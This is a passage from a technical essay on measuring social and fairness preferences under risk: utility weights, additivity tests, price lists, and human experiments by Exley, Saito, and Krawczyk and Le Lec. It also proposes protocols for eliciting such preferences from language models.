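| (100, 0), then (0, 0), then (0, 100) | (0, 0) | (100, 0) with probability q, else (0, 100) | −q/(1 − q) |
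| (0, 100), then (100, 0), then (0, 0) | (100, 0) | (0, 100) with probability r, else (0, 0) | 1/r |

Strong spite is harder to measure precisely than mild spite. An error of one percentage point in q changes the utility by about 0.016 when q is 0.2, but by 0.04 when q is 0.5.

### Utility weights and exchange rates

The number we have just measured is the weight w if the agent has the utility function u = x + wy, but not if the agent is averse to risk.

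Suppose the agent's utility from x points of its own is √x/10, which gives 0 for no points and 1 for 100 points, as before. The agent is again indifferent between a sure (0, 100) and a 40% chance of (100, 0), so u(0, 100) = 0.4. It is equally happy with 16 points for itself, because √16/10 = 0.4. This agent would therefore give up at most 16 points to bring the third party 100, while a risk-neutral agent with the same probability equivalent would give up as many as 40. Both agents have a utility weight of 0.4, but the exchange rate between the two parties' points is 0.16 for this agent and 0.4 for the risk-neutral one.

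The exchange rate tells us what the agent will sacrifice when nothing is uncertain, and the utility weight tells us which gambles it will take. An experimenter who wants both can look for three indifferences:

- between (0, 100) and a 40% chance of (100, 0);
- between (16, 0) and a 40% chance of (100, 0);
- between (16, 0) and (0, 100).

If the agent's preferences are transitive, any two of these imply the third, so measuring all three provides a check on consistency.

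The distinction matters for language models because they seem to be risk-averse. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between financial portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. All twelve were risk-averse, but to different degrees. The task had no third party. But if the same risk aversion applies to points, a model's probability equivalent will overstate how much it would give up for somebody else, and two models with the same probability equivalent may differ in generosity.

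### Testing whether the payoffs are valued separately

Even the three indifferences above don't determine the utility function. Consider these two:

- u = (√x + 0.4√y)/10
- u = √(x + 0.16y)/10

Both functions give u(100, 0) = 1 and u(0, 100) = 0.4, and both make (16, 0) as good as (0, 100). The first is additive, meaning the sum of a term for the agent's payoff and a term for the third party's. An agent with the second function cares about a weighted total of the payoffs and is averse to risk in that total.

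Two coin flips can tell them apart:

- Together: (100, 100) on heads, (0, 0) on tails.
- Apart: (100, 0) on heads, (0, 100) on tails.

In both coin flips, each party has a 50% chance of 100 points, so an agent with an additive utility function must be indifferent between them. Any strict preference shows that the agent doesn't value the two payoffs separately. With the first function above, both coin flips are worth 0.7. With the second, u(100, 100) is √116/10, or about 1.08, so Together is worth 0.54 and Apart is worth 0.7. The agent prefers Apart because, when it loses, the third party's win partly makes up for the loss.

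An inequality-averse agent prefers Together. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, Together is worth 50 and Apart is worth 50(1 − a − b), which is less whenever a + b is positive. A spiteful agent may also prefer Together. If it cares about x − y/4 and dislikes risk in that quantity, Together gives it 75 or 0, while Apart gives it 100 or −25. Both average 37.5, but Apart is riskier. We therefore need riskless menus, such as (8, 8) against (8, 4), to tell whether a preference for Together comes from inequality aversion or spite.

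An agent can also be indifferent because its dislike of inequality and its dislike of risk in the total cancel out. Indifference shows only that u(100, 100) + u(0, 0) = u(100, 0) + u(0, 100), so the experimenter should repeat the test with other amounts. All these agents maximize expected utility, unlike an agent that strictly prefers the Apart coin flip to both of its outcomes.

### Price lists, bisection and budgets

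Experimenters usually find points of indifference with a price list, a column of two-option choices in which one option gets steadily better. The row where a person switches to that option shows roughly where they are indifferent. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury made the format popular with a 2002 study of risk aversion.

In Holt and Laury's lists, the probabilities change from row to row. *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016) uses lists that keep the lottery fixed and vary the sure amount. In one of them, option A is always a 95% chance of $10, and option B rises from $0 to $10 in steps of 50 cents. If someone chooses the lottery over $8 but chooses $8.50 over the lottery, Exley records the lottery's value as $8.25.

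Some people switch back and forth between options A and B within a valuation list, which makes their answers hard to interpret. This happened in fewer than 1% of Exley's lists, compared with about 15% in earlier studies. She told participants that most people start with option A and then switch to option B, and she preselected option A in the first row. Such help produces cleaner data but makes a single switch weaker evidence of consistency. With a language model, the experimenter can put each row in a separate conversation, so the model cannot make its answers consistent by looking at earlier ones.

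Bisection needs fewer questions. The first lottery has a probability of 50%, and each answer halves the range in which the point of indifference can lie, so seven answers narrow it down to less than one percentage point. But a wrong answer permanently excludes the half that contains the point of indifference. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all seven are right only 48% of the time. Since it is easy to ask a model more questions, there is little reason to accept this risk.

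A third option is to let the agent divide a budget. *I Choose For You* (2026), a study of human participants, extends the budget method to other goods, including the high prize in a lottery that pays either the person choosing or others. A similar task could test additivity. Suppose an agent divides 100 points between itself and a third party, and a coin flip determines the payments. In one version, both receive their share on heads and nothing on tails. In the other, the agent receives its share on heads and the third party receives its share on tails.

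An agent with u = (√x + 0.4√y)/10 gives the third party about 14 points whether the two payments fall on opposite sides of the coin or both fall on heads. An agent with u = √(x + 0.16y)/10 also gives about 14 in the first version, but gives nothing in the second. Each party's chance of payment is the same in both versions, so any change in the division is evidence against additivity.

### A protocol for language models

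A language model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers, so we can estimate its whole choice curve instead of a single switching point. To measure u(0, 100), we could offer a choice between (0, 100) for certain and (100, 0) with probability p, varying p from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points. We would ask each question in a new conversation, and reverse the order of the options and swap their labels in half of the questions, so that a bias toward one position or letter doesn't shift the estimate.

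In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied models in strategic games. For each game, they drew 500 scenarios, ran 100 of them ten times each and ran the other 400 once each. This division is sensible because the repeated scenarios show how much a model's choices vary, while the others cover a wider range of trade-offs. They also adapted fifteen preference tests, some of them price lists, for use with models, but the tests of social preferences use riskless allocations.

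Buchanan and Foster required their models to answer with a single token. For open-weight models, they read the scores of the permitted answers directly, much as Saponara and colleagues did. For closed models, they estimated those scores from repeated answers.

They also show that the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, acts as the scale of the noise in a random utility model. Halving the temperature doubles λ, which makes the choice curve steeper. It doesn't move the point of indifference, because two answers with equal scores are equally likely at any temperature. This is a good reason to report that point rather than, say, how often the model chose the lottery at p = 0.5. The argument applies only to single-token answers, because if a model writes out its reasoning first, the temperature also affects the reasoning.

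The next step is to fit a curve to the answers. Abels and colleagues combine the logit formula with lapses, which are occasional choices that have nothing to do with utility. With two options, the probability of choosing the lottery is:

P(lottery) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(−λ(p − p\*)))

Here ε is the lapse rate and p\* is the probability equivalent. If p\* = 0.4, λ = 20 and ε = 0.1, the model chooses the lottery 16% of the time at p = 0.3, 50% at p = 0.4 and 84% at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9 it still chooses the lottery only 95% of the time because of lapses. Fitting that last figure alone without a lapse term would give a λ of about 6, which would make the preference look much weaker than it is.

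With this λ, no lapses and ten independent answers at each of the 19 probabilities, the standard error of p\* is about 1.6 percentage points. A model that always gives the same answer at a given probability produces a step instead of a curve. Repeating the questions then adds no information, so the experimenter should test more probabilities around the step.

Finally, the fitted utilities should predict choices that were not used to fit them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports such a test for riskless outcomes. Utilities fitted to the pairwise choices of seven models predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and the lowest accuracy for any combination of model and topic was 88.9%. Such percentages depend on the questions, because almost any reasonable utility function will predict the choice when one option is much better than the other. Some of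 the held-out questions should therefore offer options between which the agent is nearly indifferent.

One useful held-out question for lotteries tests the independence axiom. If the agent is indifferent between a sure (0, 100) and a 40% chance of (100, 0), under the axiom it must also be indifferent between a 50% chance of (0, 100) and a 20% chance of (100, 0). A failure would mean that the agent's weight on the third party changes when the third party's payoff becomes risky. Exley found such a change in people.

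### Exley's experiment on risk and giving

Exley wanted to know whether people use risk as an excuse not to give. Donors give less when their donation may achieve nothing. This could be ordinary risk aversion, but risk could also make selfishness easier to justify.

Exley recruited 100 undergraduates through the Stanford Economics Research Laboratory. Each completed 30 price lists about payments to themselves and to the American Red Cross, and received at least $20. She carried out one randomly chosen decision per person.

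The first list had no risk. Each row offered a choice between $10 for the participant and an amount for the Red Cross, which rose from $0 to $30 in steps of $2. Exley used the point where each person switched to the donation to estimate X, the amount for the charity that they found about as good as $10 for themselves. She excluded one person who switched more than once and 42 who preferred their own $10 even to $30 for the charity. For the remaining 57, the average X was $17.30.

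After a second riskless list, participants valued lotteries. A self lottery paid the participant $10 with probability P, and a charity lottery paid the Red Cross $X with probability P. P took seven values between 0.05 and 0.95. Participants valued each lottery twice, once against sure amounts for themselves and once against sure amounts for the charity. This made four blocks of seven lists, which Exley presented in random order.

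In two of the blocks, both options paid the same party, so participants never had to trade off their own money against the charity's. In the other two, one option paid the participant and the other paid the charity. Exley expressed each value as a percentage of $10 if the sure amount went to the participant, or of $X if it went to the charity. Since participants valued $10 for themselves and $X for the charity equally, the independence axiom implies that they should also value a chance P of either equally. All four percentages should therefore be equal at each P.

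When there was no competition, people treated the two kinds of risk almost identically. At P = 0.5, they valued both lotteries at about 50%. For a given person and probability, the two values were exactly equal in 42% of cases and within ten percentage points of each other in 83%. Earlier studies summarized in *I Choose For You* disagree about whether people take more or less risk for others than for themselves, so this pattern is not universal.

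When the participant's money competed with the charity's, the values moved apart:

| Lottery at P = 0.5 | No competition | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Self lottery | about 50% | about 60% |
| Charity lottery | about 50% | about 40% |

Across all seven probabilities, competition raised the value of self lotteries by 5.3 percentage points and lowered that of charity lotteries by 9.8 points. Both changes favour the participant. Even a 5% chance that the charity would get nothing reduced the value of its lottery by 32% under competition, compared with 8% without it.

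Distrust of the charity, or of the experimenter's promise to pay it, could explain why people valued charity lotteries less, but not why they also became more tolerant of risk to their own money when the alternative was a sure donation.

A more serious worry is that X may be wrong. Suppose someone answered the first list carelessly, and $X for the charity is really worth only $8 to them. They would then value a 50% chance of $X at $4, or 40% of $10, and a 50% chance of $10 at 62.5% of X. These figures are very close to Exley's. She guarded against rounding errors by choosing the highest X consistent with each person's switch, but she didn't repeat the riskless question among the later lists, which would have checked X directly.

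Two of her other results are hard to explain by careless answers. One comes from a separate task in which participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves without knowing which option gave the charity $5 and which gave it $1, though they could find out for free. Some participants chose the generous option when they knew the payoffs, but when the payoffs were hidden, they preferred not to find out and took the $6. In this group, competition lowered the value of charity lotteries by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 6 points among people who chose generously and did want to know.

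The other result is a preference reversal that doesn't depend on X. When participants valued lotteries in sure amounts for themselves, 72% valued a 95% chance of the charity's prize below a 95% chance of their own, but 63% did not value it lower when the sure amounts went to the charity. Of all participants, 42% showed both patterns, which violates transitivity, although some of these cases may be ties caused by the step size in the lists.

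Exley repeated the experiment with 44 students who decided on payments to another participant instead of a charity. The effect was similar and, if anything, larger. Villeval and her coauthors later found that people also use ambiguity (unknown probabilities) as an excuse not to give, about as much as they use known risks.

### What this means for separate measurements

An agent's choices over risky allocations may differ from what you would predict by combining its risk attitude, measured with lotteries that pay only the agent, and its weight on others, measured with riskless allocations. They did for Exley's participants. In the riskless list, participants valued a dollar for the charity at about 58 cents of their own money ($10/$17.30). In the lotteries without competition, they valued a 50% chance at about half of the prize. Together these predict a value of $5 for a 50% chance of $X for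 the charity, but participants valued it at about $4.

If we infer the value of a charity dollar from the lists with competition instead, we get 46 cents from the charity lotteries and 48 cents from the self lotteries at P = 0.5. These are rough figures based on averages, but they suggest the weight on the charity was about a fifth lower when there was risk, whichever party bore it. A single utility function with a fixed weight can't describe this.

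Separate measurements can mislead even if an agent's choices over risky allocations satisfy expected utility. The 2023 paper *Social preferences and expected utility* gives the example of Alice, who loses one unit of utility whenever her expected payoff differs from another person's. Two options are worth 10 to her on average, counting only her own payoff. Both leave the expected payoffs unequal, which lowers their average worth to 9.

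Randomizing between the two options makes the expected payoffs equal, which removes the loss. If Alice's choices in the presence of the other person satisfy expected utility, the randomization must still be worth 9 to her overall. Her own payoff from it must then also be worth 9 to her, whereas expected utility would require 10. Alice would therefore appear to dislike randomization when choosing only for herself, but not when the other person is present.

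Experiments on language models should measure the weight on the third party with lotteries that put the two payoffs in competition, and should check the result against the simpler measurements. Exley's four blocks would work for a model too, with an extra list at P = 1 in each block to test X. A model might reproduce the pattern of excuses from human text, or it might show none of it.

### Lotteries over allocations given to language models

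Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave models lotteries over allocations in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, using a Risky Dictator Game adapted from an experiment with people. The agent chooses between a sure ($10, $10) and a lottery that gives ($15, $15) with probability p and ($8, $22) otherwise. A companion game has the same payoffs, but the other player, rather than chance, decides between the lottery's two outcomes. Comparing the lowest p that an agent accepts in each game shows whether it minds being let down by a person more than being unlucky.

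The game was designed to study trust and is poorly suited to measuring social preferences. If w is below 1/6, a risk-neutral agent that maximizes the weighted sum x + wy accepts the lottery when p is at least (2 − 12w)/(7 − 7w). This threshold is 0.29 for a selfish agent and 0.57 for a spiteful one with w = −0.25. Above w = 1/6, the agent accepts the lottery at any p, so the game can't distinguish moderate from strong altruism.

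A threshold of 0.57 doesn't prove spite either. A risk-neutral agent whose Fehr–Schmidt aversion to being behind is a = 1/3 has the same threshold, and a selfish but very risk-averse agent with utility −1/x³ has a threshold of 0.58. The agent is never ahead in this game, so its choices can't separate inequality aversion from spite. To rule out risk aversion, we would need further lotteries that pay only the agent.

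Xie and colleagues also instructed the models to answer as one of 53 fictional people, each with a name, age, job and background, in order to simulate human participants. The answers therefore reflect a model's prediction of how such a person would choose, and we can't treat them as the model's own weight on another party. The models, which include GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna, are also several generations old.

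The Collective-Risk Dilemma, one of the games in Abels and colleagues' study, also amounts to a choice between risky allocations. A model and a scripted partner each receive 10 tokens and decide how many to contribute. If the total is below a threshold, both may lose some or all of the tokens they kept. The model is given the partner's rule in advance, so it can work out which lottery each contribution leads to.

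Abels and colleagues fit a utility function that is linear in both players' payoffs and has no parameter for risk aversion, so risk aversion can look like altruism. Suppose the game lasts one round, the threshold is 10, the partner contributes 5, and missing the threshold means a 40% chance that both players lose everything. If the model contributes 5, the payoffs are (5, 5) for certain. If it contributes nothing, they are (10, 5) with probability 0.6 and (0, 0) otherwise. A model whose utility is its own payoff plus w times its partner's contributes only if w exceeds 0.5. But a selfish, risk-averse model whose utility is the square root of its own payoff also contributes, because √5 = 2.24 is more than 0.6 × √10 = 1.90.

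Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, estimate risk attitude and a weight on the other party together. They paired copies of Llama 3.3 70B and gave them personas with different attitudes to risk. In each round, both agents chose one of nine locations where they could collect rewards. Locations with higher rewards also had a higher risk of a predator attack, which caused a loss. The midpoint of the two choices determined the outcome, which the pair shared equally. The agents' average weight on their partner was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people in the same task. The estimate was zero or negative for 42% of the agents.

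These weights are not comparable with the w in x + wy, because both agents always receive the same amount and neither can give up its own payoff to help or harm the other. If they also value that amount in the same way, adding w times the partner's utility multiplies each location's utility by 1 + w, which leaves the ranking of the locations unchanged when w is above −1. The estimates must therefore reflect something else, such as how willing an agent is to accommodate its partner's taste for risk. A negative estimate does not show that an agent would give up some of its own payoff to reduce its partner's.

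## Fair chances, fair outcomes and the limits of expected utility

Methods that measure utilities with lotteries assume that an agent values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. An agent that cares about fairness may not, because a lottery can be fair even when none of its outcomes is. Such an agent violates the independence axiom without making a mistake. An experimenter who overlooks this may dismiss the agent's answers as errors or calculate the wrong utilities from them.

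### The mother's coin

The problem first came up in welfare economics, when John Harsanyi considered in 1955 a planner who chooses between lotteries that affect other people. He showed that if the planner and everyone affected satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever they all are, the planner must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of those people's utilities.

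Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum of people's expected utilities leaves no room for fair procedures. Suppose only one of two people can have an indivisible good, and the planner doesn't mind which. The weighted sum gives a coin flip the same value as handing the good to either person. The coin flip seemed better to Diamond because it gives both people a chance.

In 1989, Mark Machina illustrated the objection with a story about a mother who has two children and one treat that she cannot divide. As Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012) retell the story in *Dictating the Risk*, she may be indifferent about which child gets the treat and still strictly prefer to flip a coin.

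Under expected utility, an agent can't rank a coin flip between A and B above both A and B. The utility of the coin flip is the average of the utilities of A and B, which can't exceed the larger of the two. The same result follows from independence, without using numbers. Suppose the agent likes A at least as much as B. By independence, this ranking still holds after we mix each of them half and half with A. Mixing A with itself gives A, and mixing B with A gives the coin flip, so A must be at least as good as the coin flip.

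Several theories relax expected utility by letting people distort probabilities, which helps explain the Allais paradox. These theories don't explain the mother's choice because, as Brock and colleagues point out, any theory in which a higher chance of the preferred outcome is always better still predicts that an agent will choose that outcome for certain.

Unlike Machina's mother, who gets nothing herself, an agent that chooses between risky allocations is one of the two parties. *Social Preferences under Risk* (Saito, 2013) illustrates this case with two brothers, both football fans. One of them finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl. If he goes secretly, he will feel guilty. If he tells his brother and they flip a coin, they have equal chances, but he will feel envious if he loses.

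### Two kinds of fairness in one function

Chances are fair (ex ante fairness) when the parties can expect equal amounts before the draw, and outcomes are fair (ex post fairness) when they hold equal amounts after it. The two coin flips from the additivity test show the difference. Together gives the parties (10, 10) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, while Apart gives them (10, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails. Both flips give each party an even chance of 10, but only Together guarantees equal outcomes.

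Saito combines the two concerns in one function:

V = d · U(expected allocation) + (1 − d) · (expected U)

Here U is the Fehr–Schmidt function, in which a measures aversion to being behind and b measures aversion to being ahead. The first term applies U to the two parties' average payoffs, so it penalizes unequal chances. The second applies U to each outcome and then takes the average, so it penalizes unequal outcomes. The weight on chances is d, which lies between 0 and 1.

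An agent with a = 1 and b = 0.6 values (10, 0) at 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 and (0, 10) at 0 − 10 = −10. Apart has an expected allocation of (5, 5), which is worth 5, but its two outcomes are worth (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average. Apart is therefore worth 5d − 3(1 − d), or 8d − 3.

| Weight on chances | (10, 0) for sure | (0, 10) for sure | Apart | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 4 | −10 | −3 | 5 |
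| d = 0.5 | 4 | −10 | 1 | 5 |
| d = 0.9 | 4 | −10 | 4.2 | 5 |
| d = 1 | 4 | −10 | 5 | 5 |

At d = 0.9 the agent prefers Apart to getting either of its outcomes for certain, as the mother does. At d = 0.5 it prefers to take the 10 points for itself. Its preference switches at d = 0.875, so this agent must care far more about chances than about outcomes before it gives up a sure prize for a coin flip.

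For any a greater than b, the agent chooses the coin flip if d is at least (1 + a − b)/(a + b). This threshold exceeds 1 when b is below 1/2. So under Saito's function, an agent shares its chances equally only if it is also willing to split a sure sum equally.

The table also shows that an agent can satisfy the independence axiom and fail the additivity test, or the reverse. With d = 0, the agent satisfies independence but prefers Together to Apart. With d = 1, it is indifferent between them but violates independence. With d = 0.5, it fails both tests, although it never chooses the Apart coin flip over (10, 0). Saito notes that an agent with any dislike of inequality violates independence whenever d is above zero.

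Saito's function satisfies a weaker form of independence, in which the third lottery has to be an equal allocation such as (5, 5). Mixing each of the other two lotteries with an equal allocation doesn't change who is ahead in expected payoffs, so it gives an agent with this function no reason to reverse its preference.

### Fudenberg and Levine's two results

The conflict between fairness and independence doesn't depend on Saito's function. In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) give the example of someone who likes (8, 5) at least as much as the more equal (7, 7). Suppose a coin flip gives (1000, 0) on heads, and the person chooses only between (8, 5) and (7, 7) for tails. Since the other party gets nothing on heads, the person may now prefer (7, 7) on tails.

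Fudenberg and Levine's fairness of chances towards the other party means only that there is some sacrifice a person wouldn't make for certain but would make on a coin flip whose other outcome is bad enough for the other party. This contradicts independence, because (1000, 0) is common to both options and shouldn't affect the choice.

Models of social preference usually describe choices without risk, and there are two obvious ways to extend them to lotteries. One is to average the utilities of the outcomes. Fudenberg and Levine show that five well-known models, including those of Fehr and Schmidt and of Andreoni and Miller, cannot express a concern for fair chances when extended this way. The other is to apply the utility function to the expected payoffs, but this removes the concern for fair outcomes, so Together and Apart become equally good. Saito's function is a weighted average of these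 two extensions.

Fudenberg and Levine also prove that an agent that cares about fair outcomes can't have a fixed attitude to its own risks. Suppose an agent has transitive preferences, prefers Together to Apart and doesn't care which side of the coin we call heads. If the third party receives 10 on heads and nothing on tails, the agent would rather win its own 10 on heads than on tails, because this gives Together.

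We can now swap the third party's payments. If the agent's ranking of its own lotteries didn't depend on when the third party wins, the agent would still want to win on heads. But winning on heads now gives Apart, which the agent likes less. An agent that cares about equal outcomes therefore has to know when the third party wins before it can rank its own lotteries. This is another reason not to rely on a risk attitude measured without a third party.

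### Does the coin belong in the outcome?

A defender of expected utility can reply that these examples describe the outcomes too crudely. Losing the treat in a fair coin flip is different from losing it because your mother favoured your sibling. If we count these as different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the mother's preference no longer violates expected utility. In the worked example, (10, 0) is worth 4 when the agent chooses it directly, but the two outcomes of a fair flip can have utilities that average 4.2.

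But we could use this reply to excuse any choice. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. We can remove the cycle by treating "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes. If we may redefine the outcomes after seeing the answers, no answers can violate the axioms, so it means nothing when an agent satisfies them.

Redescription also makes utilities harder to measure. To find the probability equivalent of an outcome, an experimenter must be able to offer that outcome for sure. But they can't offer "(10, 0) as the result of a fair coin flip" for sure, because then there would be no fair coin flip. The redescribed outcomes have utilities in theory, but price lists and choice curves can't measure them directly.

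A better approach is to fix the richer description in advance and apply it to every choice. We can read Saito's function as doing this, with the utility of an outcome depending only on the allocation that comes about and the allocation that the parties could expect beforehand. This version of the theory is still testable. Suppose each party has the same expected payoff in two lotteries. If we mix each lottery with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, each party's expected payoff is still the same in both mixtures. The concern for fair chances then cancels out, and independence must hold. Together and Apart are such a pair, so an agent that prefers Together must still prefer it after we mix both with (10, 0).

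### People who share their chances

Experiments with human dictators show that many people do give away chances when only one party can win. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, ran such an experiment in Amsterdam with 128 participants, who were either dictators or passive recipients. Each dictator divided ten tokens between the two, under three different rules:

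- Without risk, each token paid a tenth of a prize.
- With one die, each token gave its holder a 10% chance of the prize, and exactly one party won.
- With two dice, the chances were the same, but the draws were independent, so both parties could win or lose.

The prizes were 20 euros for each party, or 10 for one and 30 for the other.

These rules separate concern for fair outcomes from concern for fair chances. With one die and equal prizes, the outcome is always unequal, so a dictator who cares only about outcomes and would rather win than lose keeps all the tokens. With two dice, the same dictator may share. For example, an agent with a = 1, b = 0.6 and d = 0 gives away five tokens without risk, one with two dice and none with one die. A dictator who cares only about chances treats the one-die and two-dice rules alike, because each party's chance of winning is the same under both.

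About half the dictators were completely selfish. Krawczyk and Le Lec looked more closely at the 35 who gave at least one token in the riskless tasks. With equal prizes, these dictators gave away 2.43 tokens on average without risk, 1.98 with two dice and 1.34 with one die. The riskless figure is probably a little too high, because they selected these dictators for giving in the riskless tasks. This selection doesn't affect the comparison between the two lotteries, where the evidence for a difference is moderate, with p-values from 0.009 to 0.12 depending on the test and on which prizes it includes.

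Neither kind of fairness alone fits these averages. Some of the 35 participants could have cared only about chances and others only about outcomes, so Krawczyk and Le Lec also classified them individually. By fairly lenient criteria, 32% acted as if only chances mattered and 15% as if only outcomes mattered. Another 25% fit both descriptions, mostly because they gave little in either lottery, and 28% fit neither.

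Saito's function does not fit one detail of the results well. It predicts that dictators in the one-die task with equal prizes give five tokens or none, but gifts were spread quite evenly between one and five. A reviewer suggested that some dictators gave a token just to make a good impression, since the recipients would learn what they had decided.

Brock and colleagues ran a similar experiment at the University of Maryland with 152 students, half of whom were dictators. Each dictator completed six tasks, dividing 100 tokens in each. In the ordinary dictator game, where a token was worth ten cents, they gave away 21 tokens on average. When each token was instead a 1% chance of a $10 prize that only one party could win, they gave away 18 on average, and 43% of them gave something. The difference in averages was not statistically significant.

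In two other tasks, only the recipient's payoff was risky. Each token the dictator passed on gave the recipient a 1% chance of $10 in one task and a 2% chance of $5 in the other. Dictators gave less in both tasks than in the ordinary game, although the expected payoffs were the same. Brock and colleagues conclude that people care about both chances and outcomes.

In a comment on this experiment, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) accept that both concerns are probably important but argue that the data provide little evidence of this. Gifts in the tasks that best separate chances from outcomes did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary game. Risk aversion could explain the smaller gifts in the other two tasks, because a dictator may think that a 1% chance of $10 is worth less to the recipient than ten cents.

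Their remaining objection is that the recipients in Maryland learned only how much money they got. In the ordinary game this usually revealed the dictator's decision, but in the lotteries a selfish decision could be mistaken for bad luck. The data support this objection. In the lottery task with the $5 prize, 50 tokens give the recipient a 100% chance of winning, so giving 50 tokens guarantees both parties $5, just as it does in the ordinary game. Yet only half as many dictators gave 50 tokens in the lottery task. Since the outcomes and the chances are identical, neither kind of fairness can explain the difference.

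The comment doesn't undermine the finding that many people give away chances when only one party can win, which a concern for equal outcomes can't explain.

### Randomizing for other reasons

Some people choose a coin flip for reasons other than fairness. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) develops a theory in which people randomize on purpose in choices that affect nobody else, and attributes this to the same cause as other violations of expected utility. A control task without a third party is therefore essential.

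Saito describes an experiment in which Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni let 60 people choose between one euro for themselves, one euro for the Red Cross and a coin flip between the two. A quarter chose the coin flip. People randomized much less often in comparable choices that affected only themselves, which suggests that the presence of another party matters.

In a further experiment, 157 people chose the probability of receiving one allocation rather than another, in steps of ten percentage points. When the allocations were (10, 10) and (0, 0), only five people chose a probability between 0% and 100%, so careless answers were uncommon. But when the allocations were (4, 16) and (0, 0), some people chose intermediate probabilities. Saito's function can't explain this. Every mixture gives the other party four times as much as the dictator in expectation, and the value of the mixture changes at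 a constant rate with the probability, so either 0% or 100% is best unless all probabilities are equally good.

The same people also chose between (4, 16) and (2, 8). Suppose someone cares only about expected payoffs, and their favorite multiple of (4, 16) is (2, 8) or smaller. They would choose at most a 50% chance of (4, 16) when the alternative is (0, 0), and no chance of it when the alternative is (2, 8). About 10% of people made the first choice, but only about 2% made the second. So a concern for chances alone doesn't explain why people randomize, even if we allow more flexible functions than Saito's.

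### After the coin has landed

A preference for fair chances creates a problem after the coin flip. In Machina's example, the child who lost can argue that the mother prefers flipping a coin to giving the other child the treat, so she should flip again. If the mother accepts this argument each time, she will never hand over the treat. Machina answers that the child who lost has already had a chance, and the mother may take that into account.

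An agent with Saito's function faces the same problem. Suppose d = 0.9 and a coin flip has just given the agent (10, 0). Accepting this allocation is worth 4 and flipping again is worth 4.2, so the agent will keep flipping unless it takes into account the chance that the third party has already had.

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni et al., 2020) studies people who choose what is fair before a draw, then reverse their choice once they know more about the result. Their preferences could be inconsistent over time, or they could be following a simple rule, such as dividing equally whatever is still undecided, and be content to reapply it whenever the situation changes. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter can ask people in advance whether they want to make their first choice binding. Those who expect to give in to a later temptation have a reason to say yes, but those who are content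 to reapply their rule do not.

Similar conflicts arise when people judge the results of other people's gambles. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) found that many participants judged risk-taking only by the opportunities people had beforehand, but most favoured some redistribution after the results were known.

### Telling a fairness concern from an error

Ignoring fairness of chances can badly distort a measured utility. The earlier agent with a = 1 and b = 0.6 has a utility of −10/4 = −2.5 for (0, 10), on a scale where (0, 0) has utility 0 and (10, 0) has utility 1. To estimate this utility, we use the same method as for a spiteful agent. We find the chance q of (10, 0) that makes a lottery between (10, 0) and (0, 10) as good as (0, 0) for the agent, then calculate −q/(1 − q).

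If d = 0, the agent is indifferent at q = 0.71 and the formula gives the correct answer. If d = 0.9, the agent is already indifferent at q = 0.35, because this lottery divides the chances fairly evenly. The formula then gives −0.54, so we would greatly underestimate how much the agent dislikes being behind.

When an agent violates independence in a lottery over allocations, the most useful extra question repeats the test with an equal allocation as the common part. Suppose the agent chooses between (1, 1) and (10, 20), first for sure and then as the result on tails. With a = 1, b = 0.6 and d = 0.5, the values are:

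| What happens on heads | Value with (1, 1) | Value with (10, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No coin, the choice is certain | 1 | 0 |
| (20, 10) | 7.5 | 11 |
| (15, 15) | 8 | 7.5 |

The agent prefers (1, 1) to (10, 20) when either is certain. If the choice applies only on tails and heads brings (20, 10) regardless, the agent switches to (10, 20), because the two unequal allocations balance out. If heads brings (15, 15) instead, nothing offsets the inequality of (10, 20), and the agent returns to (1, 1). An agent that reverses its choice only when the heads allocation is unequal is probably concerned about fair chances, because random errors or a general dislike of mixtures would produce reversals with (15, 15) too.

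This test is also much more sensitive than offering a coin flip against its own outcomes. In this example, the reversal appears at any d above about 0.06, whereas the agent prefers the Apart coin flip to (10, 0) only when d is above 0.875. Many agents will prefer (10, 20) to (1, 1) from the start. For them, the experimenter should replace (1, 1) with an equal allocation that they like slightly better than (10, 20).

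However, a reversal with (15, 15) doesn't prove that the agent made an error. If its dislike of a gap grows faster than the gap itself, mixing in an equal allocation can also change its ranking. The experimenter should then add a choice where fairness gives no reason to randomize, such as one between (10, 10), (6, 6) and a coin flip over the two. An agent that often picks the coin flip likes randomizing for its own sake, favors whichever option is listed third or has misunderstood the question.

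If the evidence points to fairness, the next step is to estimate d. Saito suggests first measuring a and b with sure allocations and then using a lottery in which only the other party's payoff varies. For example, the agent gets 10 for certain, while the third party gets 20 or 0 with equal probability. We look for the equal allocation (c, c) that the agent finds just as good, and calculate:

d = 1 − (10 − c) / (5(a + b))

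For our agent, c = 6 gives d = 0.5. Its own payoff in the lottery is always 10, so risk aversion about its own points doesn't affect the lottery's value. But aversion to risk in the third party's points would lower c and lead us to underestimate d.

With a language model, the experimenter also has to decide what to tell the model about earlier draws. A model that answers each question in a new conversation has no record of earlier draws, so it can't take into account that the third party has already had a chance. To test whether past chances affect its choices, we can offer the same choice between (10, 0) and a coin flip twice, once without any history and once after stating that a fair flip has just awarded the model the 10 points.

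## Whether models' choices obey the axioms of expected utility

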